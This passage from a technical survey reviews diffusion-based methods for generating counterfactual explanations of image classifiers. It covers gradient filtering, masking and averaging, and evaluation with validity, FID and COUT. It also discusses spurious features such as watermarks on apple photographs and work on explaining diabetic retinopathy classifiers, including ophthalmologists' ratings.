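Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, put a diffusion model in front of the classifier and attack the two together. For an original image *x* and a target class *y′*, they solve

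$$\arg\min_{x'}\; L\big(F_\tau(x'),\,y'\big)+\lambda_d\,d(x',x)$$

The filter $F_\tau$ adds noise to *x′* up to level τ and then removes it step by step. The classifier receives the filtered image, and the gradient of its loss passes back through all the denoising steps to *x′*. The attack updates *x′* in this way 50 times. It does not strictly limit the size of the perturbation, but an $l_1$ or $l_2$ penalty keeps the image close to the original.

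Denoising does more to remove an adversarial pattern than adding noise does. Noise alone would not stop the pattern, because random changes to a classifier's score mostly cancel while computed ones add up. If $\bar\alpha_\tau$ is 0.9, for example, the noise has a standard deviation of about a third relative to the photograph, or 42 brightness levels when pixel values run from −1 to 1. The diffusion model can hardly separate a pattern of one or two levels from that noise, so it tends to replace the pattern with ordinary photographic texture. Shapes and colours that occur in real photographs are more likely to survive.

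Jeanneret and colleagues describe this as making the classifier robust without changing its weights. The gradient is therefore that of the filter and classifier combined, a more robust system than the classifier alone. For faces, they set τ to 5 out of 25 or 50 steps, low enough for a filtered photograph to look like the original and keep its class.

The filter still alters details such as hair, so a second stage restores them. It measures how much each pixel has changed, widens the changed areas, and keeps those above a threshold as a mask. It then adds noise to the altered picture again and removes it step by step, each time replacing everything outside the mask with an equally noisy copy of the original. The counterfactual therefore differs from the original only inside the mask.

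On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the second stage reduced the average number of changed facial attributes from 3.48 to 2.94 when the target attribute was smiling. The share of valid counterfactuals stayed at about 99.8%. Changes to the restored areas were therefore not needed to change the decision, although those areas may still have contributed to the original one.

The filter makes noise harder to exploit but does not rule it out. The attack uses a shortened denoising sequence to save computation. In a further experiment, Jeanneret and colleagues passed the altered portraits through the shortened sequence again, without a mask, and almost all were valid. With the full sequence, only 93.4% were. The new decision therefore seems to have depended on the particular filter used in the attack for roughly one picture in fifteen. This is plausible because an attack that follows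 the gradient through a filter can adapt to it.

The three researchers had earlier developed DiME, which also uses only the explained classifier to guide a diffusion model. At each noisy stage, DiME finishes the denoising to give the classifier a clean image, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of steps. The new method was 3.6 times faster. On traffic scenes that the classifier labels as either "drive forward" or "slow down", 99.9% of the new method's $l_1$ counterfactuals were valid, compared with 91.7% for DiME. But DiME produced more varied counterfactuals for the same image, partly because it changes more of the background.

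The method was less successful on ImageNet: when it changed zebras into sorrel horses or the reverse, 47% of the counterfactuals were valid with the $l_1$ penalty and 81% with $l_2$. For cheetahs and cougars, the figures were 77% and 95%. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) also uses a diffusion model to remove attack noise and adds a causal graph of how the images and their labels arise.

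### Comparing the gradient with the generator's own

Farid and colleagues remove parts of the classifier's gradient instead of filtering the image. They use a latent diffusion model, which adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the image called the latent. An encoder produces the latent, and a decoder turns it back into pixels.

Their diffusion model can generate images with or without a class label or text prompt. This gives it an implicit classifier, as Bayes' rule shows. For a latent *z* and a target class *c*,

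$$\nabla_z\log p(c\mid z)=\nabla_z\log p(z\mid c)-\nabla_z\log p(z)$$

The noise estimates give both terms on the right, up to a common factor. Subtracting the estimate made without the label from the one made with the label therefore gives a gradient for the target class, with no need to train another classifier.

The method starts from a noisy version of the original's latent. Each denoising step then works as follows:

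1. The diffusion model estimates the noise twice, with and without the target class. The difference gives its own class gradient *r*.
2. The estimate without the class yields a prediction of the clean latent, which the decoder turns into an image.
3. The explained classifier evaluates this image, and its gradient *g* passes back through the decoder and the diffusion model to the noisy latent.
4. The filter compares *g* with *r* separately in each small patch of the latent and sets *g* to zero where they disagree.
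5. The method rescales what remains to a fixed length, adds a term that pulls the image towards the original, and takes a denoising step.

For patch *i*, with an angle limit γ, the filter is

$$\tilde g_i=\begin{cases}g_i & \text{if }\angle(g_i,r_i)\le\gamma\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In practice, a patch is a single latent position, which holds only three or four numbers, and γ is between 45 and 55 degrees.

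This filter only partly eliminates the influence of an auxiliary classifier, although Farid and colleagues say that it does so completely. The diffusion model still determines which pieces of the gradient survive. In three dimensions, a random direction lies within 45 degrees of a given one about 15% of the time. About 15% of the gradient from a classifier with random weights would thus still pass the filter, and every surviving piece would point roughly towards the target class as the diffusion model represents it. If all pieces have the same size, about a tenth of the filtered gradient's squared length lies along the diffusion model's own class gradient. With cone projection, the robust classifier's corresponding share is a quarter if the gradients are perpendicular.

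The rescaling in the last step then gives this remainder the same strength as a trained classifier's gradient. A random network could therefore produce some recognisable features of the target class. Farid and colleagues didn't test a random network, so it isn't clear how strong the effect is in practice.

They evaluated the method on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. In the table, the image-space method explains a robust ResNet-50 and the others explain a standard one. Split FID, which Jeanneret and colleagues proposed, compares counterfactuals from one part of the dataset with original photographs from another part.

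| Method | Valid (%) | FID | Split FID | Average $l_1$ change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-space, $l_{1.5}$ | 83.8 | 22.4 | 28.4 | 5,038 |
| Diffusion with cone projection | 84.0 | 23.9 | 29.0 | 6,453 |
| Latent diffusion, no filter | 98.4 | 21.7 | 27.1 | 12,337 |
| Latent diffusion, filter with class labels | 83.1 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 12,375 |
| Latent diffusion, filter with text prompts | 84.4 | 21.0 | 26.5 | 11,577 |

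With class labels, the filter makes the pictures look much more like photographs but lowers validity by 15 points. So for at least 15% of the photographs, the unfiltered search changed the decision and the filtered one didn't. In these cases, the user can't tell from the filtered result whether the filter removed noise or a feature that the classifier uses but the diffusion model doesn't associate with the class.

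The text version has a much worse FID than the class version. Its diffusion model hadn't been trained on ImageNet, which suggests that the generator's training data matter a good deal. But the text version can be applied more widely. Farid and colleagues used it to explain classifiers of faces, pets and flowers, including two whose features were learned without class labels. They didn't need the classifiers' training data, and producing four counterfactuals took 156 seconds, compared with 210 for cone projection.

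Measured in $l_1$, both filtered versions change the photograph about twice as much as cone projection does. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average change is 15 or 16 brightness levels per value, compared with 8 for cone projection. Farid and colleagues attribute the difference to the decoder, which fills in fine detail that the search doesn't control.

### The filter on documents

In *DocVCE*, Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2025) applied the same gradient filter to scanned business documents after early experiments without it produced adversarial examples. A publicly available autoencoder added coloured marks to grey pages, so they first retrained one on 11 million document images. Methods that do without a robust classifier can therefore still require a lot of generator training.

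Document classifiers often respond to layout and fonts, and the search changed whole pages. Saifullah and colleagues therefore added a refinement stage that uses only the classifier. It divides the counterfactual into four patches and restores the original content in one patch at a time. If the page keeps its new class and the classifier's confidence drops only a little, the original content stays. If the class changes, the stage divides that patch into four smaller ones and tries again, down to 16 by 16 pixels.

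On 10,000 pages of 16 document types, the refinement reduced the average $l_1$ change for a ConvNeXt classifier from 7,034 to 1,739. Mean confidence fell from 99.8% to 93.5%, and the share of valid counterfactuals stayed at 98.6%. In one example, the search had turned a letter into a memo by changing the title, the header and the signature. The refinement kept only the header change, which was enough to change the classification.

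This stage uses the classifier's output, rather than assumptions about what matters, to remove many changes that came only from the generator. But it can also remove changes that matter. If the changes to the header and the signature would each be enough to make the page a memo, the stage undoes whichever it tries first and keeps the other. The researchers also warn that it may not work well on natural images, which lack the clear separation between text and background found in documents.

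### Pruning and averaging

Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, set the gradient to zero outside the area that supports the original class, which they locate with Score-CAM, a heat-map method. They then alternate between changing the latent inside this area and denoising it with Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, while keeping the background nearly fixed.

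They prove that the pruned gradient still raises the target's probability if the step is small enough. Let *u* be the full gradient and *v* the pruned one. Since *v* is a copy of *u* with some entries set to zero, their dot product is $\|v\|^2$, and

$$\cos\angle(u,v)=\frac{\|v\|_2}{\|u\|_2}$$

which is positive unless the pruning removes everything. If the area contains a quarter of the gradient's squared length, the angle is 60 degrees.

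Pruning also makes invisible changes harder to find, because each remaining value has to change more, as in the earlier linear example. A large change can still be noise, so the diffusion model has to turn it into fur or stripes. Luu and colleagues also give that model the target class as a text prompt.

For zebras and sorrel horses, 98.5% of Luu and colleagues' counterfactuals for a ResNet-50 were valid, compared with 88.0% for the class-label version of Farid and colleagues' method and 81.0% for the better version of Jeanneret and colleagues' method. These figures are only roughly comparable because Luu and colleagues used larger images. Their method is slow, taking about 150 seconds per image, and depends on the size of the chosen area. A stricter threshold reduced validity from 100% to 95% on 100 test images.

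Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, keep the whole gradient but average it over time. (The first author is the Väth of the 2023 oracle experiments.) They apply the classifier to an estimate of the clean image, as cone projection does, and replace each new gradient $g_t$ with a running average:

$$\nu_t=0.99\,\nu_{t-1}+0.01\,g_t$$

where $\nu_{t-1}$ is the average from the previous denoising step. The average reaches back over roughly 100 of the 400 denoising steps. Parts of the gradient that keep changing direction mostly cancel, and parts that point the same way for many steps remain.

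The test data included pictures of three kinds of sports ball on a white background. With averaged guidance towards "baseball", the classifier classified 91% of the generated pictures as baseballs, up from 30% without guidance. More importantly, the FID between the generated pictures and real baseballs fell from 155.2 to 18.5, a drop that invisible noise could hardly have caused. But the diffusion model had been trained on only three kinds of ball, so weak guidance may have been enough to make it generate the right one.

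Vaeth and colleagues generated new pictures from pure noise rather than altering existing photographs, so their results don't show whether averaging produces good counterfactuals. They also use "robust" to mean trained on images with diffusion noise, not adversarially trained. On small CelebA portraits, their method reached an FID of 13.9 for the target class, slightly outperforming such a noise-trained classifier, but this doesn't show that the method could replace the adversarially trained classifier in cone projection.

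### Restricting what the search can change

*DiG-IN* restricts the search to images that a text-to-image model can generate. As Wang and colleagues describe the method, it leaves Stable Diffusion unchanged and uses gradients to optimise two of its inputs: the initial latent and the numerical encoding of the prompt. The search therefore has to find inputs that make the generator produce a picture of the target class, and can't add a pattern directly to the pixels.

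Other methods restrict the search to part of the image. RCSB confines all changes to a chosen region. *FiRe* (2026) argues that a fixed region may no longer fit once the image and its evidence for each class have changed. *MaskDiME* (2026) therefore recalculates its masks from the classifier's gradients during denoising.

*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines a changing mask with a new way to treat the gradient. It uses flow matching, in which a network learns a velocity that carries noise towards a realistic image. The search starts from a mixture of 60% of the original image's latent and 40% noise, then follows the velocity for 20 steps.

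At each step, the classifier's gradient gives a push *u* towards the target class, and the network gives the velocity *v*. If the two don't oppose each other, the method uses *u* unchanged. If they do, it splits *u* into a part $u_\parallel$ along the line of *v* and a part $u_\perp$ perpendicular to it, and weakens only the first:

$$\hat u=u_\perp+(1-\beta)\,u_\parallel,\qquad \beta=\min\{1,\,-2\cos\angle(u,v)\}$$

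For example, if the velocity is (1, 0) and the push is (−0.28, 0.96), the cosine is −0.28, so β is 0.56 and the push becomes (−0.12, 0.96). At angles of 120 degrees or more, the opposing part disappears.

Zeng and colleagues run the network without class labels, so this correction adds no separate information about what the target class looks like. That is an advantage over the filter of Farid and colleagues. But unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the correction has a noticeable effect only if the classifier consistently pushes against the flow.

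The mask is a stronger restriction. At each step, Grad-CAM produces a heat map for the target class, and the method keeps the highest-scoring 5% of pixels for smiles, 12% for age and 30% on ImageNet. It takes the largest connected area among them, widens it slightly, and lets the classifier influence only that area. At the end, it copies all other pixels from the original photograph.

The table shows the results Zeng and colleagues report for adding or removing a smile in high-resolution CelebA portraits. The third column gives the average number of facial attributes that change. The correlation difference measures how much the method disturbs the usual correlations between attributes. Lower is better in every column except the last.

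| Method | FID | Split FID | Attributes changed | Correlation difference | Valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 2.63 | 1.82 | 97.0 |
| Jeanneret and colleagues, $l_1$ | 3.2 | 20.2 | 1.56 | 2.61 | at least 95 |
| Farid and colleagues, text | 13.6 | 25.8 | 2.44 | 1.68 | – |
| Luu and colleagues | 7.6 | 24.9 | 1.32 | 5.08 | – |
| RCSB | 3.0 | 20.0 | 1.22 | 3.22 | 98.9 |
| *MaskDiME* | 2.5 | 18.1 | 1.41 | 2.67 | 99.4 |
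| Zeng and colleagues | 2.2 | 17.4 | 1.30 | 2.28 | 99.6 |

The newest methods have the best FID scores, and Zeng and colleagues' method is also 2.5 times as fast as *MaskDiME* and 58 times as fast as DiME. Copying most of the photograph would by itself improve the ordinary FID, but the split FID also favours these methods, by a smaller margin.

The two middle columns rank the methods differently. DiME and the method of Farid and colleagues, which use no mask, change the most attributes but disturb the usual correlations least. RCSB and the method of Luu and colleagues change few attributes but have the highest correlation differences. A possible reason is that real smiles also affect the eyes and cheeks, which a small mask may exclude. The value for Luu and colleagues is less comparable because they explained a different classifier.

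Zeng and colleagues also cite LeapFactual, which uses flow matching to generate counterfactuals for any type of model. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the classifier into the diffusion model. An intermediate layer represents concepts that people can understand, which users switch on or off to see how the image changes. The method avoids gradients from a separate classifier, but it explains its own built-in classifier, not one that a developer already uses.

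### What the generative model may hide

An image-space search can return any image within its perturbation budget, so it can add lettering to an apple if the robust classifier relies on lettering. A method that uses a generator can show a feature the classifier relies on only if the generator can produce it. Such methods are designed to suppress patterns that a standard classifier relies on but people can't see. They may also suppress visible features that are rare in the generator's training images or lie outside the mask.

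Suppose most smiling people in a classifier's training data stand in front of a bright background, and the classifier has learned to use that brightness as a cue for smiling. A method that can change only a small area around the mouth will widen the mouth until the decision changes. The result is valid, realistic and close to the original. The user will conclude that the classifier relies on the mouth, and no score in the table will show that it uses the background.

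Some scores even improve when a counterfactual hides a spurious feature that the classifier uses. Farid and colleagues point out that a high number of changed attributes may reflect spurious correlations in the classifier rather than a fault in the method. If a smile classifier also responds to make-up, for example, a faithful counterfactual may have to add make-up, which worsens its score.

The generator can also add features independently of the classifier. After completing the attack, Jeanneret and colleagues passed the altered portraits through the diffusion model once more, without the classifier. The number of changed attributes barely changed (3.48 before and 3.43 after), but the correlation difference fell from 3.05 to 1.68. They took this as a sign that the diffusion model captures how facial attributes depend on each other. It also means that some attributes in the finished picture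 may have changed only because they usually occur together in photographs.

Text-to-image models make this problem harder to control because they have learned associations from huge image collections. Farid and colleagues warn that social biases in these models may appear in the counterfactuals and mislead users. *FiRe* similarly criticises methods that use text guidance or latent diffusion for relying on information from outside the classifier being explained.

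### Evidence beyond validity and FID

Most of these evaluations measure whether the counterfactual is valid, how realistic it looks and how close it is to the original. Saifullah and colleagues use only these criteria to compare their document method with its predecessor. The face experiments add networks that check a person's identity and count changed attributes. These networks assess the face, but they don't show which features the explained classifier used.

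To compute a score called COUT, researchers copy pixels from the counterfactual into the original photograph, starting with those that changed most, and record the classifier's probabilities along the way. The score is the average probability of the target class minus that of the original class, so it lies between −1 and 1. The target's probability should rise early if the largest changes caused the new decision, and late if a faint pattern across the whole picture caused it.

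For zebras and sorrels, Jeanneret and colleagues' method scored −0.45 with $l_1$ and −0.25 with $l_2$. These negative scores mean that, on average, the classifier still favoured the original class during the transition, which suggests that the most visible changes often weren't enough to change its decision. Farid and colleagues' method scored −0.06 with class labels, and Luu and colleagues' scored 0.68. However, a method that changes only a small area can score well more easily, because its transition is complete after a few per cent of the pixels. A high score therefore shows that a small area was enough to change the decision, but not that the classifier usually relies on that area.

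Luu and colleagues also computed heat maps for the finished counterfactuals and found that these highlighted the changed features. This is weak support, because they had used the same heat-map method to choose the area to change.

Tests on real photographs are more convincing, because no generator is involved. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that many of their changes from "young" to "old" added a frown. When they photographed one person without and then with a frown, the classifier's answer changed from "young" to "old". They also noticed that the smile classifier seemed to respond to high cheekbones and red cheeks. It labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up increased its confidence. The researchers chose these single cases after browsing their results, but the cases show that a counterfactual from a generator can reveal a real property of the classifier.

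Farid and colleagues took images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified and generated counterfactuals towards the correct class. One counterfactual gave a young bald eagle a white head, which suggested that the network fails on eagles too young to have one. Others suggested that it misclassifies painted wooden spoons as maracas and closed-toe sandals as running shoes. The researchers then found 50 more photographs of each kind on the internet. The network misclassified 88% of the young eagles, 74% of the spoons and 48% of the sandals.

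They retrained the network's last layer on half of these photographs, and the error rates on the other half fell by 40, 32 and 16 percentage points. The eagle result is strong, since a ResNet-50 misclassifies only about a quarter of ordinary ImageNet photographs. These tests confirm faults that the counterfactuals showed but can't reveal faults that the generator obscured.

Jeanneret et al., Farid et al. and Vaeth et al. did not test a classifier with random weights or one in which they had planted a spurious feature. The 2023 random-network experiment covered cone projection, and its result doesn't carry over to the methods here because each gives the generator a different role. Testing a random network would be particularly informative for methods that use the target's name as a prompt or a filter.

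A developer who already uses an accurate classifier may still find these methods worthwhile, because a robust replacement would usually be less accurate. She can also check some of the generator's influence by running the method of Farid and colleagues with and without its filter. Photographs whose class changes only without the filter are worth examining, because the classifier and the generator give weight to different features in those images.

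The developer could plant a feature to test whether the generator hides what the classifier uses. She could train a classifier on photographs in which every cat picture has a small blue square in one corner, then request the change from dog to cat. A faithful method should add the square, but a diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs may be unable to draw it, and a mask around the animal would exclude the corner. She should also try changing a marked cat to a dog, where the generator only has to paint over the square. If the method removes the square but never adds one, the generator probably can't draw it. If the method does neither, the search is missing a feature that the classifier depends on.

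## What these counterfactuals have revealed about classifiers

Researchers can learn something true about a classifier from a counterfactual only if it suggests a claim they can check on ordinary images. The lettering on the green apples is the best-documented example. Validity and FID don't measure whether researchers have learned anything true about the classifier.

### The watermark on the apples

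When Boreiko and colleagues computed counterfactuals for the target class "granny smith" with their robust ImageNet network, they kept seeing marks that looked like text, even though almost none of the training photographs show apples with writing on them. They suspected watermarks, the pale lettering that picture agencies print across preview images, and checked the class's 1,300 training photographs by hand. They found watermarks on 90 of them, and 53 of those were iStockphoto's. Other ImageNet classes also contain watermarked images, but none seems to have such a large share of a single watermark.

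Because a pattern in the training data doesn't prove that the network uses it, the researchers drew an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark over the test photographs and classified them again. The network had recognised the bell pepper with a confidence of 0.95, but with the watermark it classified the pepper as a "granny smith" with a confidence of 0.65, although no apple features had been added.

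They ran the same test on two standard classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a far more accurate EfficientNet-B7. In the table, precision is the share of photographs the classifier labels "granny smith" that show one, and recall is the share of granny smith photographs it labels correctly. Each cell gives the percentage before and after adding the watermark.

| Classifier | Accuracy, all classes | Precision, "granny smith" | Recall, "granny smith" |
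|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5 → 50.4 | 61.1 → 43.8 | 73.3 → 70.0 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.0 → 62.3 | 90.3 → 53.2 | 93.3 → 83.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6 → 84.1 | 90.3 → 68.3 | 93.3 → 93.3 |

The drops in precision are large, but the classifiers mislabelled only a small fraction of the watermarked photographs as granny smiths. The percentages fit a test set with 30 granny smiths, or about 30,000 photographs across all 1,000 classes. The standard ResNet-50's precision fell from 90.3% to 53.2%, which in a test set of that size is a fall from 28 correct labels out of 31 to 25 out of 47. The watermark thus raised the number of photographs mislabelled as granny smiths from 3 to 22 for this network, from 14 to 27 for the robust network, and from 3 to 13 for the EfficientNet.

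The watermark also causes errors unrelated to apples, because its lines resemble parts of bows, safety pins and reels. But a rough check using the accuracies shows that it pushes photographs towards "granny smith" much more than towards a typical class, as the hypothesis predicts. With the watermark, the standard ResNet-50 got about 4,100 more photographs wrong, so an average class gained about 4 false labels, while "granny smith" gained 19. For the robust network, the average gain was about 2, compared with 13 for "granny smith". For the EfficientNet, it was less than 1, compared with 10.

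A second overlay with different lettering would have made the test stronger, because the networks may respond to any pale text. Boreiko and colleagues describe the effect as more false positives with basically no change in false negatives. That is accurate for the EfficientNet and nearly accurate for the robust network, but the standard ResNet-50 missed three more of the 30 apples.

The EfficientNet learned partly from JFT-300M, a much larger private image collection, and the researchers infer that this collection contains the same artefact. That may be true, but the network also learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs, which could explain the result even if JFT-300M contains no watermarks.

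### Diving cages and anglers' hands

Boreiko and colleagues found another fault by comparing shark classes. Counterfactuals for "white shark" very often contained grid-like structures, while those for "tiger shark" and "hammerhead" did not. In one example, starting from a photograph of a coral reef, the search for "tiger shark" produced a shark coming in from the left, while the search for "white shark" produced only a grid. Both searches used the same photograph and network, so the grid must reflect something the network had learned about white sharks in particular. It probably comes from the cages that protect underwater photographers, since parts of them appear in many of the training photographs. Adding bars apparently lets this network reach "white shark" with a smaller change to the image than adding a shark would.

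The coral reef photograph contains neither a shark nor a cage. A heat map can only mark regions of a given picture, so a developer using one to find the association between white sharks and cages would need a photograph that contained both, and would have to notice that the map covered the bars. A counterfactual search can reveal the same association from any suitable underwater scene.

The third case concerns the tench, a freshwater fish. Some counterfactuals for this class contained human fingers or even faces, because many of the training photographs show anglers holding up their catch. Researchers already knew that people often appear in photographs of certain fish, so this case is more a check that the method can find a real bias than a discovery.

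The evidence for the cages and the hands is weaker than for the watermark. Boreiko and colleagues show example photographs from both classes but give no counts, and they didn't add bars or fingers to test photographs to see whether the decision changed. Pasting a cage into a picture convincingly is harder than printing text over it, but photographs of empty diving cages would serve the same purpose.

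They found all three faults by looking at pictures, and they leave an automatic search for future work. They don't report how many classes they inspected or how often a suspicious pattern turned out to have no source in the training data, so a developer can't estimate how much work it would take to audit 1,000 classes this way or how many false leads to expect.

### Whether the findings apply to standard classifiers

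Two standard classifiers share the watermark weakness that the robust network's counterfactuals revealed, and one of them is 29 percentage points more accurate than the robust network. The watermark finding is therefore relevant beyond the robust network, which gets only 57.5% of photographs right and which few developers would use in a product. Without the test on other networks, they could reasonably object that the counterfactuals explain a classifier nobody cares about. All three networks probably have the weakness because they learned from the same apple photographs and because adversarial training doesn't discourage a feature as visible as lettering.

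This answer covers biases that come from shared training data, but it doesn't make the robust network's counterfactuals valid explanations of other networks in general. Boreiko and colleagues tested only the watermark on standard classifiers, and they did so after finding its source in ImageNet, which made success more likely. A robust network may also use visible features that a standard one ignores, and its counterfactuals can't reveal the invisible patterns that a standard one uses.

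A robust network is therefore most useful to such a developer for finding suspicious features in her dataset. She can test whether her own classifier relies on each feature by adding it to photographs or removing it, which requires no gradients, generator or further robust training.

The lettering was missing when Augustin and colleagues applied cone projection to Swin and ConvNeXt. Either these two networks don't respond to the watermark or the method failed to show that they do. Printing the watermark on test photographs would show which explanation is right, but Boreiko and colleagues ran that test on different networks.

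*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) later made the search for such features systematic, without using counterfactuals. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions in which data vary, and visualises a network's "neural PCA components" to see what each one responds to. It calls a spurious feature harmful when its presence alone is enough to trigger the class, which is a stricter test than the watermark experiment. For the white shark, the network would have to label a picture of an empty cage as a shark.

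Neuhaus and colleagues used their findings to build Spurious ImageNet, a dataset for measuring how strongly any ImageNet classifier relies on the harmful features. They also offer SpuFix, a correction that reduces this reliance without new labels or retraining. Counterfactuals are thus one of several ways to find such faults, and real photographs are better for measuring a fault once it is known.

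### A robust and a standard network combined for eye disease

In medicine a large loss of accuracy is unacceptable, so a robust network can't simply replace a standard one. But doctors can judge whether a counterfactual shows real signs of disease. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Fundus photographs, which are colour pictures of the back of the eye, show it as tiny bulges in the blood vessels (microaneurysms), bleeding and yellowish deposits (exudates).

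Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2022), in *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, trained two ResNet-50s to distinguish healthy eyes from eyes with at least moderate disease. They left out the mild cases, which are difficult even for doctors. One network had ordinary training. The other had TRADES, a form of adversarial training that minimises

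$$-\log\hat p(y\mid x)+\beta\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\epsilon}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,\hat p(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to penalise the largest change in the prediction within distance ε. The researchers set ε to 0.25 and β to 6. They found that lowering β during training can raise accuracy but makes the explanations worse. They therefore kept β high and recovered the accuracy by averaging the probabilities of the two networks:

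$$\hat p_{\text{average}}(k\mid x)=\tfrac12\big[\hat p_{\text{standard}}(k\mid x)+\hat p_{\text{robust}}(k\mid x)\big]$$

In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on healthy eyes and its accuracy on diseased eyes, and robust accuracy is for $l_2$ changes of up to 0.1. The first three columns report results on a public Kaggle competition dataset, which also supplied the training images. The last column reports results on Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 photographs.

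| Classifier | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy, Messidor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.5 | 85.8 | 15.2 | 89.5 |
| Robust | 78.4 | 71.6 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| Average of both | 89.7 | 85.2 | 19.4 | 87.9 |

About 80% of the eyes in the Kaggle data are healthy, so a program that called every eye healthy would match the robust network's accuracy. The average of the two networks is as accurate as the standard network on the Kaggle data and 1.6 points less accurate on Messidor. It is also almost as easy to fool as the standard network, so it is surprising that its counterfactuals are readable.

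The averaging explains this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the standard network gives a diseased eye a 0.02 probability of being healthy and the robust network gives it 0.30, for an average of 0.16. Invisible noise could raise the standard network's probability to 0.98 and leave the robust network's at 0.30. The average would then be 0.64, which changes the decision. An attack can stop there, but a counterfactual search uses its whole budget to raise the probability further. To reach an average of 0.99, both networks must give at least 0.98, and the robust one will normally do so only if the lesions visibly fade.

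It also follows that the visible changes may mostly reflect the robust network. The researchers made maps from the counterfactuals by marking the 4% of pixels that had changed most, and compared them with annotated lesions in 41 photographs from an Indian dataset. With the $l_{1.5}$ distance, the intersection over union was 0.07 for the standard network, 0.13 for the robust one and 0.13 for the average of the two. The average scored the same as the robust network on all five kinds of map tested, including two from older attribution methods. The average therefore seems to get its accuracy from the standard network and its visible changes from the robust one.

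Strictly speaking, the explanation is still faithful, because the averaged classifier is the one in use and it gives the counterfactual that confidence. Cone projection lacks this advantage, since its robust network is not part of the classifier it explains. Even with the averaged classifier, a doctor could be wrong to take the added lesions as the reason for an accurate diagnosis if that diagnosis came mostly from the standard network.

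An overlap of 0.13 is also low. If the changed area and the lesions were the same size, they would share about 23% of their area. The two attribution methods scored slightly higher for the averaged classifier, at 0.15 and 0.14. The measure is somewhat unfair to these counterfactuals, though, because they make the disease more pronounced and can add lesions where the eye had none, and even a convincing new lesion lowers the score.

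When the search turned images of diseased eyes into healthy ones, it smoothed out bleeding and exudates, which suggests that the classifier uses the right signs. But it often hid lesions under artificial blood vessels. In one photograph it left an artefact near the optic nerve untouched, and Boreiko and colleagues conclude that the classifier correctly ignores it. That conclusion is too strong, because a counterfactual can leave a feature unchanged even if the classifier uses it. They also found that the $l_4$ distance, which spreads changes more evenly than $l_2$, gave the most natural pictures, while $l_{1.5}$ made them look like cartoons. The preference for $l_{1.5}$ on ImageNet therefore doesn't hold for every kind of image. These judgements of the pictures are the researchers' own, since no doctors rated them.

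### What ophthalmologists could and couldn't detect

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) included expert ratings in their work on the diffusion-based method, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*. They started from 92,745 fundus photographs of 27,926 people. Their standard classifier had a balanced accuracy of 80.7% and their robust one 74.4%. They combined the two using cone projection.

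Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers then tried to spot the counterfactuals. In each of 80 trials, they saw two real photographs and one counterfactual for up to 20 seconds and picked the image they thought was generated. Half of the trials used diffusion counterfactuals and half used image-space ones. The participants found 36.3% of the diffusion counterfactuals (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%), which is compatible with the 33.3% expected from guessing. The image-space counterfactuals were easy to spot, and ophthalmologists found 90.4% of them and AI researchers 80.6%.

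All three images in a trial belonged to the same class, so a counterfactual never appeared beside its original, which came from the opposite class. The task therefore measures whether a counterfactual looks like a photograph of an eye. A participant could fail to spot one even if the method had changed the wrong thing.

In a second experiment, which tested the content of the counterfactuals, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real photographs and 20 counterfactuals as healthy or as diseased enough to refer to a specialist. Their grades matched the label of the real photographs 81% of the time and the target class of the counterfactuals 78% of the time. The difference is not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to establish that the two rates are equal. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.65, so if the 81% for real photographs is exact, the true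 rate for counterfactuals could be anywhere from about 64% to 88%.

The researchers also chose these 20 counterfactuals from those that more than five participants had taken for real, so they were among the best the method produced. One of the ophthalmologists in both experiments and two of the four AI researchers had co-written the paper. This is a moderate concern for image quality, because the participants didn't know which image was generated, but someone familiar with the method may know what its mistakes look like.

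The ophthalmologists had the same role here as the oracle networks in the ImageNet experiments, but were far better judges. Their answers are good evidence that the counterfactuals show the target class, but we can't tell from them how much the classifier contributed. Ilanchezian and colleagues report that the diffusion model removed lesions even when only the standard network guided it. With the same guidance, the lesions it added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable. The diffusion model may therefore be responsible for much of the change when a diseased eye becomes healthy, and the robust network for much of the change when a healthy eye becomes diseased.

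Measured by failure rate, however, changing a diseased eye into a healthy one was harder. At the setting the researchers chose, the classifier still labelled 14% of these counterfactuals as diseased, while only 1.4% of the changes from healthy to diseased failed. Weakening the pull towards the original image reduced both failure rates but began to alter the blood vessels.

The results were less favourable for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces cross-sections of the retina. In the same three-image task, ophthalmologists beat chance in all four classes, and they picked out 66.7% of the counterfactuals that were supposed to look healthy. The group's 2023 paper had concluded that experts couldn't tell such pictures from real scans, a conclusion that holds for fundus photographs but not for OCT.

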